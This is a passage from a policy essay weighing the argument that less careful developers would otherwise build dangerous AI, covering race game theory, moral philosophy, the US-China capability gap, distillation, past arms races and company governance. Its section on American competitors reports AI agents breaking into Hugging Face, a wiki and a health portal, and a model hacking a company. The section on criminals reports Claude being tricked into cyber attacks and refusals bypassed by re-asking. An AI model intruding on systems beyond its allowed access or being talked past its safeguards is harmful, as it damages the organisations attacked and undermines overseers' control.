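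Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no support for either prediction. In a further analysis of 338 players, people more often chose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also encouraged it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The setback in the game also affected only the player who had taken the risks, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. But the pattern fits the worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of lagging behind could lead otherwise responsible officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

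### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People who make the replacement argument often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. The right-hand column below shows their payoffs, and the middle column shows the same payoffs with one number changed to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

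| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races alone | 12 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2 to the racer, 0 to the other |

In both games, a player who is certain that the other will race should race too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. The replacement argument is right to that extent. The games differ in what would make the players stop racing.

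Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a player who is sure that the other will hold back does better by racing, getting 12 points instead of 10, so somebody has to change the payoffs. If a government fined every racer 3 points, a player would get 9 points by racing alone and lose 2 if both raced, so both would hold back whatever they expected of each other. Laws, liability and treaties with penalties can work this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that drug companies also gain from reaching the market first but do not race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation, lawsuits and the market make unsafe products expensive.

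In the assurance game, the players need evidence that the other will hold back more than they need punishment for racing. With the payoffs in the table, a player does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players race out of fear in an assurance game, but out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating that a rival will never stop can cause the race in an assurance game, though it does little harm in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway.

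According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, the AI race becomes an assurance game, in which neither side would want to build the system if the other had stopped, once the chance that the winner loses control is high enough. That chance has to exceed 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

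*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result for a winner-takes-all race. Because a catastrophe would hit every player alike, its size cancels out of each player's decision about whether to wait, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The results seem to differ because waiting avoids the catastrophe in a model where both sides can hold back, but not in one where somebody will deploy the system anyway. Believing that someone will inevitably build dangerous AI can therefore remove the main selfish reason for not building it.

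Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies over time and find that both games can occur. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading company's capabilities move further beyond it. The companies race when the danger is low, but when it is moderate they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example with moderate danger, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed down.

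When the danger is high enough, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races, because a period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up. This holds even though the companies in the model care only about their own profits. The argument that someone worse would do it anyway is therefore weakest where the danger to the developer itself is greatest, provided that the developer recognises the danger.

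The argument fits best when the rival that is ahead would pause and the one behind would race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading and a lagging state and finds four possible situations. Both may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may be willing to pause if they trust each other. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, so a less careful actor takes the place of a careful one. This happens only if the laggard fears a catastrophe too little to be deterred. When the two states are level, the more likely danger is that both race. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

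These models also complicate the finding that information is dangerous, because companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if they can't see what the others are doing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once, and a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep responding to each other, and they find it harder to pace themselves when new capabilities stay hidden, because a cheat can build up a lead before anyone notices. Gan imagines companies that publish every capability finding at once. No company could then get ahead, which would remove the reason to hurry, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

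### When any one developer can release the danger

Some dangers do not depend on who wins. If several companies have models that could help someone design a pathogen, any one of them can create the danger by publishing its model's weights. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study such decisions by imagining a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best, because one member who underestimates the harm is enough.

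Suppose ten companies have a dangerous model and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. None of them needs to be malicious or even unusually careless. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may well be the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

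The curse supports the part of the replacement argument that says one company's restraint makes little difference. If one of the ten companies resolves never to publish, the chance that somebody will falls only from 40 to 37 per cent. But that reduction is still a benefit, and in the example the company does no harm by holding back.

The unilateralist's curse also gives a developer a reason to doubt itself. A company that goes ahead when others with similar evidence have held back may be the one that made the mistake. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people defer more to the group when any one of them could act alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's Curse* suggests deciding as a group or deliberating with others first, and gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one example of what can happen otherwise.

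Conformity can also be dangerous. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, remarks that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. An engineer who publishes a safety warning that colleagues want to suppress is also acting unilaterally. Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that the group has good motives. If every member would profit from going ahead, their agreement is weak evidence that going ahead is safe. A developer that defers only to its competitors might just be joining the race, so it should also listen to people with no stake in it.

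### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that calculating whether going ahead lowers the risk could settle what a person ought to do. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with greater zeal.

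A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would say that George should take the post, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He also objected to how obvious utilitarians would find it.

Williams was arguing against the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On that view, George has to work on weapons because somebody else would otherwise work on them harder. His opposition to weapons may be one of the convictions he has built his life around, but it counts only as one more preference to weigh against the rest. Williams thought that a morality that demands this attacks people's integrity, because it cuts them off from the convictions their actions ought to express.

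The worked example shows how much weight this objection would need to change the decision. With the first set of numbers, the careful company's own system accounts for 3 percentage points of the risk if it stays (60 per cent of 5), and the rival's for 6. If it leaves, its own share falls to zero and the rival's rises to 15. Someone who considers causing a disaster worse than failing to prevent one would therefore favour leaving only if they gave the harm the company itself causes more than three times as much weight as the harm the rival causes. Williams would have rejected any such weighting, but refusing can have serious consequences, mostly for other people, and those exposed to the weapons would have little reason to care whether George kept his integrity.

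Integrity is also a stronger reason for a person than for a company. An engineer deciding whether to join a frontier developer is in nearly the same position as George. The developer has no life built around its convictions, although its founders and staff do.

George's case is in some ways too favourable to the replacement argument. The laboratory already exists, it has one vacancy, and the colleague knows who would fill it. George can also do good by working slowly, whereas a frontier developer has to stay near the front of the race to have any influence. The parallel would be closer if George could keep the zealous chemist out only by founding a second laboratory and inventing better weapons.

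### Small shares of a joint harm

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, discussed the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The excuse can mean that one person's contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else will do it anyway. Glover thought each version needed its own reply.

For small contributions, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans to eat. At first, each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl. Later the bandits develop scruples, and each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed no one, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover answers that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause the harm, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it.

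The same problem affects reasoning from marginal risk, which Anthropic's RSP rejected in 2023 and later accepted in some circumstances. Suppose five companies release models that are equally useful to someone planning a biological attack. Each can truthfully say that its release added almost nothing, because four similar models were available. If regulators accepted that defence from all five, nobody would be held responsible for the danger they created together.

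Glover was more sympathetic to the argument that somebody else will do it. He judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he accepted that refusing would not prevent the harm if another person would do the same thing. But he warned people to look for less obvious effects before relying on this argument. A refusal can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make the work more respectable. For an AI developer, such effects could be large. A famous company that keeps developing AI attracts investors and researchers to the field, and some of them will go to its rivals.

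Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), held that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference. Parfit argued that each person still acts wrongly because their acts together kill him. Two developers that each go ahead because the other would are in a similar position. Together they could have prevented the outcome, even if each is right that it could not have done so alone.

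The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, whatever difference each of them made. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft attacked that hardly any single crew affected how much of the city burned. On this view, a developer that joins a reckless race is complicit in it even if the race would have gone on without that developer.

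But complicity does not always make an action wrong. An official may be right to stay in a brutal government to help its victims escape. Those who are complicit should, however, have to provide evidence that their participation helps, and not just say that someone worse would have taken their place. The official should be able to point to people who escaped, and a developer that joins a dangerous race to make it safer should be able to show that it has done so.

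### Who decides which developer is the careful one?

Every competitor can claim to be the careful one. Suppose that both companies in the worked example put their own accident risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 15. Each stays in the race, believing that it makes the world safer. At least one of them is wrong, and their competition creates the haste that raises both risks. They may both be sincere, because each sees its own safety work in detail and knows little about its rival's, which gives it a reason to trust itself more.

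The replacement argument also implies that if the companies agreed about which of them was more careful, the other one ought to withdraw. With the first set of numbers, the rival's withdrawal would lower the risk from 9 to 5 per cent. A developer that takes the argument seriously should therefore be able to describe the kind of competitor it would withdraw for. OpenAI did something like this in 2018. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* quotes its pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. But the pledge left OpenAI to decide whether any rival met that description, and a company that believes it is the most careful will rarely conclude that one does.

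Part of this judgment is factual. An outside evaluator with enough access could assess a company's safeguards and check whether they are as good as the company says. Comparing two companies would require access to both, and neither can grant access to the other. A government could require companies under its own laws to provide access, but no existing body could require this of both American and Chinese developers, so claims about which of them is more careful rest on much thinner evidence.

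Even perfect evidence would not settle whether anyone should run a 9 per cent risk of catastrophe, because that depends on what other people should have to bear. The developer is badly placed to decide this, since its owners and staff stand to gain far more from going ahead than most of the people at risk. An outside forum needs to judge the decision, and on Grant and Keohane's participation model that forum would have to represent people in every country. A national legislature represents only some of them, but it has a better claim to decide for them than a company does.

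A developer that argues someone worse would take its place could at least open its reasoning to challenge. It could name the rival, say how likely the replacement is and how much worse the result would be, and state in advance what evidence would make it stop. It could then let people with no stake in the answer check those estimates. Without some such check, outsiders have no reason to believe its claim over the same claim from its competitors.

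## Would less scrupulous actors in fact fill the gap?

Whether anyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner because a frontier developer stopped depends on who the rivals are: Chinese developers, American competitors or criminals. Chinese developers are several months behind the leading American ones and have far fewer chips. They also make some of their progress by copying American models, so they would probably slow down if the whole American industry did. If only one company stopped, they might not slow down, because they could keep copying its competitors' models.

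### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of an earlier American model that performed about as well. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at the ability to carry out cyber attacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

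| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
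| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber attacks only | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), cyber attacks only | About 4 months |

Most of the recent estimates fall between four and eight months, but other measures give very different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap in performance at 2.7 per cent. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, described a widening gap. It reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored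 65. In January the best Chinese model had been only 4 points behind the leader.

Part of that change comes from the new version of the index, which gives more weight to long, complex tasks and to non-public questions. Chinese models do worse on both. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

Even an accurate figure in months measures only how long ago an American model reached the level that Chinese models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that this is different from how long Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level. They may need longer if American progress has sped up.

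The gap also varies by ability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, but in only one of ten attempts.

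Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of months.

### The shortage of chips

Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an analysis of the production plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Nvidia, its American counterpart. By that analysis, Anthropic writes, Huawei will make 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison understates the American advantage in production because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

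But it overstates the American advantage in chips in use, because Chinese developers also run American chips, some bought legally, some smuggled and some rented abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead in AI compute at about nine to one. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

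Chip smuggling into China has been substantial. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the export rules did not cover when Anthropic wrote its paper. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, Amodei accepted that smugglers would get tens of thousands of chips into China, but he thought export controls could still keep a Chinese company from acquiring a million, because purchases on that scale are hard to hide.

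On 19 November 2026 a new US rule began restricting Chinese access to large amounts of American computing power abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to need a year or more, instead of six months, between major releases if it loses all its overseas compute. The estimate comes from unnamed people familiar with the company, and a company under sanctions may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Still, it suggests that access to chips limits Moonshot's progress more than ideas or ambition do.

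The argument that foreign developers would fill the gap is weaker if they are short of chips. A Chinese developer without enough chips cannot speed up just because an American company has paused. The paused company's rented chips would probably go to other American companies, which can legally use them. A pause might bring Chinese developers more customers and revenue, but they could not spend all of that money on the chips they most need.

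Parrack goes further, concluding that the United States could slow down and stay ahead. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. It could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. The main risks are that China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or that export controls fail.

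In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He proposed building a two-year lead, so that American developers might spend six months of it making their systems safe. If Parrack is right, American developers already have much of the advantage Amodei wanted, though in chips rather than time. That advantage would matter little if China could steal the finished models, and Parrack notes that American developers are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing them.

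### How much Chinese developers copy

Developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models against the owners' terms, using fake accounts or resellers that hide their customers' identities.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). They have a point, since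 distillation is not itself illegal, but this does not address the complaint about fake accounts.

One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The available numbers do not show whether less scrupulous actors would fill the gap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, gathers Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies exchanged at least 44.8 million messages with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for more than 28 million of those messages in about six weeks. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, the fewest of the four, yet CAISI considered DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek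 may have copied other companies' models or needed less help. SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

Better evidence comes from what happens when distillation becomes harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not, and one of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous source's account of one delay at one company, but it is what we would expect if copying made a real difference. Kimi K3's weak results on cyber attacks may also be a sign of copying, as The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests. A model trained on another model's answers may acquire only the abilities those answers demonstrate.

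Chinese developers also make advances of their own. mtslive, in *America First*, credits them with several techniques that American developers have since adopted, so published research flows in both directions. Falling costs also help them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of compute in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. In early 2025, Amodei estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years, and many more developers could afford to train one without copying anybody.

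Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow," which means staying close behind in models, catching up in chips, and gaining the advantage by using AI across the economy. This strategy depends on someone else leading the research.

### Would a pause slow the followers too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the American part is large, a slowdown in America also slows China.

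Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, that Chinese developers would advance at half their present speed without American help, and that every American developer stops today. Chinese developers could still learn from the American models already on sale, so they might reach today's American level in 7 to 14 months. After that they would have nobody to copy, and progress that would have taken them a year would take two. The half-speed assumption is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast they would advance alone.

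The reply that followers would slow down too is therefore strong for new dangers when the whole American industry slows down, but weak for dangers that existing American models already pose, because a pause does not remove those models. It also hardly helps one company deciding whether to pause alone. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could distil OpenAI's and Google's models instead, losing only whatever Claude did better.

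A company can also hold back by finishing a model but not selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese developers cannot query a model that outsiders cannot use, although they might still steal it. This probably slows a developer's followers more than any other step it can take alone, and the developer can continue its own research. But the risk of losing control of the model remains inside the company, and nobody else gets more time to prepare for what the company builds next.

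In China, too, another company could take the place of DeepSeek or Moonshot if either decided to be careful. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones. A cautious Chinese manager therefore has the same excuse for going ahead that American managers use.

### American competitors

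The premise is much easier to defend among American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the ten highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index in December 2026. If one of the three paused, the other two would still have their own chips, researchers and unreleased models, so they would not need to copy anything. They would also compete for the paused company's contracts, as other suppliers did when Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier.

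It is less clear that they would be more dangerous. OpenAI has the worst public record of the three this year. Over the summer, its agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki and entered a non-public Australian health statistics portal. According to Parrack, the company has notified more than 100 organisations of suspicious activity by its agents. Meta, another American developer, said in August that one of its models had hacked another company. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to news reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them properly.

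OpenAI also had to pause training and cancel the release of a model, which Parrack estimates set it back by weeks to months. A careless rival does not necessarily arrive sooner, because accidents can use up the time it saved on precautions. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more careful could still cite these incidents as proof that it must stay in the race. The interruptions were too short to show whether other companies speed up when a competitor stops, and no frontier developer has paused for long enough to test this.

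Congress could bind all these companies with one law, but it cannot bind Chinese ones. Even the threat of such a law gives careless companies a reason to behave better, as Amodei told ChinaTalk.

### Criminals

Criminals rarely train powerful models themselves. They depend on the models developers sell or publish, and many are now available. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyber attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models, or bought illicitly resold access to closed ones. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

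Open-weight models suit attackers because they are cheap and nobody can switch them off. In its July tests, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers could usually get past a refusal by asking again. A criminal with the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

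A careful company's safeguards can still make a difference, even though attackers can misuse closed models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025 by pretending to be testing their defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have been watching.

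Criminals, then, still get each level of capability, but a few months after the leaders. A company that keeps its most dangerous model off the market can delay them by about that long. The delay helps only if people use it to fix weaknesses. Mozilla did so in Firefox with help from Mythos Preview, but many organisations had still not fixed old, well-known weaknesses by autumn. Bernardi and colleagues argue that as training gets cheaper and the number of developers grows, limits on models will become less effective, and societies will need to rely more on defences and on repairing the damage.

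### Three older races

Governments applied versions of the replacement argument to weapons long before anyone applied them to AI. People often cite three cases from the Second World War and the Cold War, which support different conclusions.

Biological weapons are the case that best supports the argument that less scrupulous actors would fill the gap. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

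Here the United States, a democracy, held back while the less accountable Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. The case shows that a rival may cheat on an agreement that nobody can check, and that it may not follow the other side's example. It does not show that American restraint caused the expansion. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace the expansion partly to scientists who persuaded Soviet leaders of the promise of genetic engineering. Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. They would have had at least as much reason to expand if the Americans had continued openly.

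The Soviet Union kept building biological weapons after Nixon renounced them, but that does not show that his decision left the world worse off. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological ones. An American arsenal would not have prevented the accident at Sverdlovsk, and it would have made the Biological Weapons Convention, which most countries have since joined, much harder to negotiate.

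Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1939 refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and their fear helped start the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers confirming how far behind the Germans were.

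Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project only because he thought an Allied bomb would deter a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled his colleagues' reasons for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

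Rotblat's story shows how easily a project can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. By the time evidence arrived that there was no rival, the laboratories had money, staff and momentum, and almost nobody took the news as a reason to stop. His story also shows the value of deciding beforehand what would change one's mind, as he had in effect done. It does not prove that the Allies were wrong to begin, because nobody in 1939 could have known how the German work would turn out.

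The Manhattan Project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Spies inside the project passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was closely based on it. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb anyway, but probably a year or two later. A developer that races to stay ahead of a rival risks giving that rival its research if its security is too weak.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistake about who was ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much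 of the Soviet Union, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high. The United States was well ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman. The Soviet Union built up its own force and overtook the American total around 1970.

People who profit from a race can exaggerate a rival's strength without lying, by choosing the most alarming reading of uncertain evidence. AI companies that ask for export controls or lighter regulation have a similar interest in exaggerating. The missile gap claimed in 1960 did not exist, but other gaps may be real, and the Soviet Union did build up its arsenal in the years that followed.

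Evidence about China's AI is also far better than evidence about Soviet missiles was before satellites. American officials can download and test Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the results so far support neither the claim that China is about to take the lead nor the claim that it is years behind. But officials cannot test models that Moonshot has not released, and they cannot learn from existing models how fast Moonshot would move if American developers stopped. They would need to know that above all before relying on the replacement argument.

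## To whom do AI companies in democracies answer?

A frontier developer in a democracy must explain itself to its directors and investors, to a few regulators and sometimes to a court. Since this autumn, outside experts have also worked inside some of these companies. Most of these people can ask questions and some can impose penalties, but very few can stop a company from training or using a dangerous model.

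### Directors, trustees and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against the owners' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the directors, and since an appointment in April 2026 those directors have made up a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order a pause, but they can choose directors who would. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees pick their own successors and that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the rules without the trustees' consent.

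Under the current RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a model is safe enough, then tell the board and the Trust. The directors could still object, but the company would already have decided. The Trust has more say over external review, since it must approve the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at any time.

OpenAI has a stronger check on paper. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A committee of the Foundation can order safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, also obtained a promise that directors would ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.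 But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

OpenAI's board has also shown that formal power can fail in practice. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

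At other companies, the founders can outvote everyone else. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Other shareholders can sell their shares or question these men at annual meetings, but can't replace them.

Investors have paid for speed, though they might also demand caution, because a catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with commitments that large. The public cannot enforce the public purpose of a public benefit corporation. In Delaware only stockholders can sue over it, and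 they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### Staff who object

Staff often see a danger before directors do. Anthropic gives unredacted copies of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Such agreements were an obstacle at OpenAI, which until 2024 could threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

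California law now protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous reporting channel. Staff who go to the press have less protection.

Employees who cannot change a company from within can resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said the companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A resignation can attract much attention, but it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic, and outsiders cannot check most of what that person knows.

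### Duties in law

The most detailed American rules are two state laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply mainly to large developers. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, and sets its strictest requirements for companies whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. All three laws treat the number of calculations used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it is.

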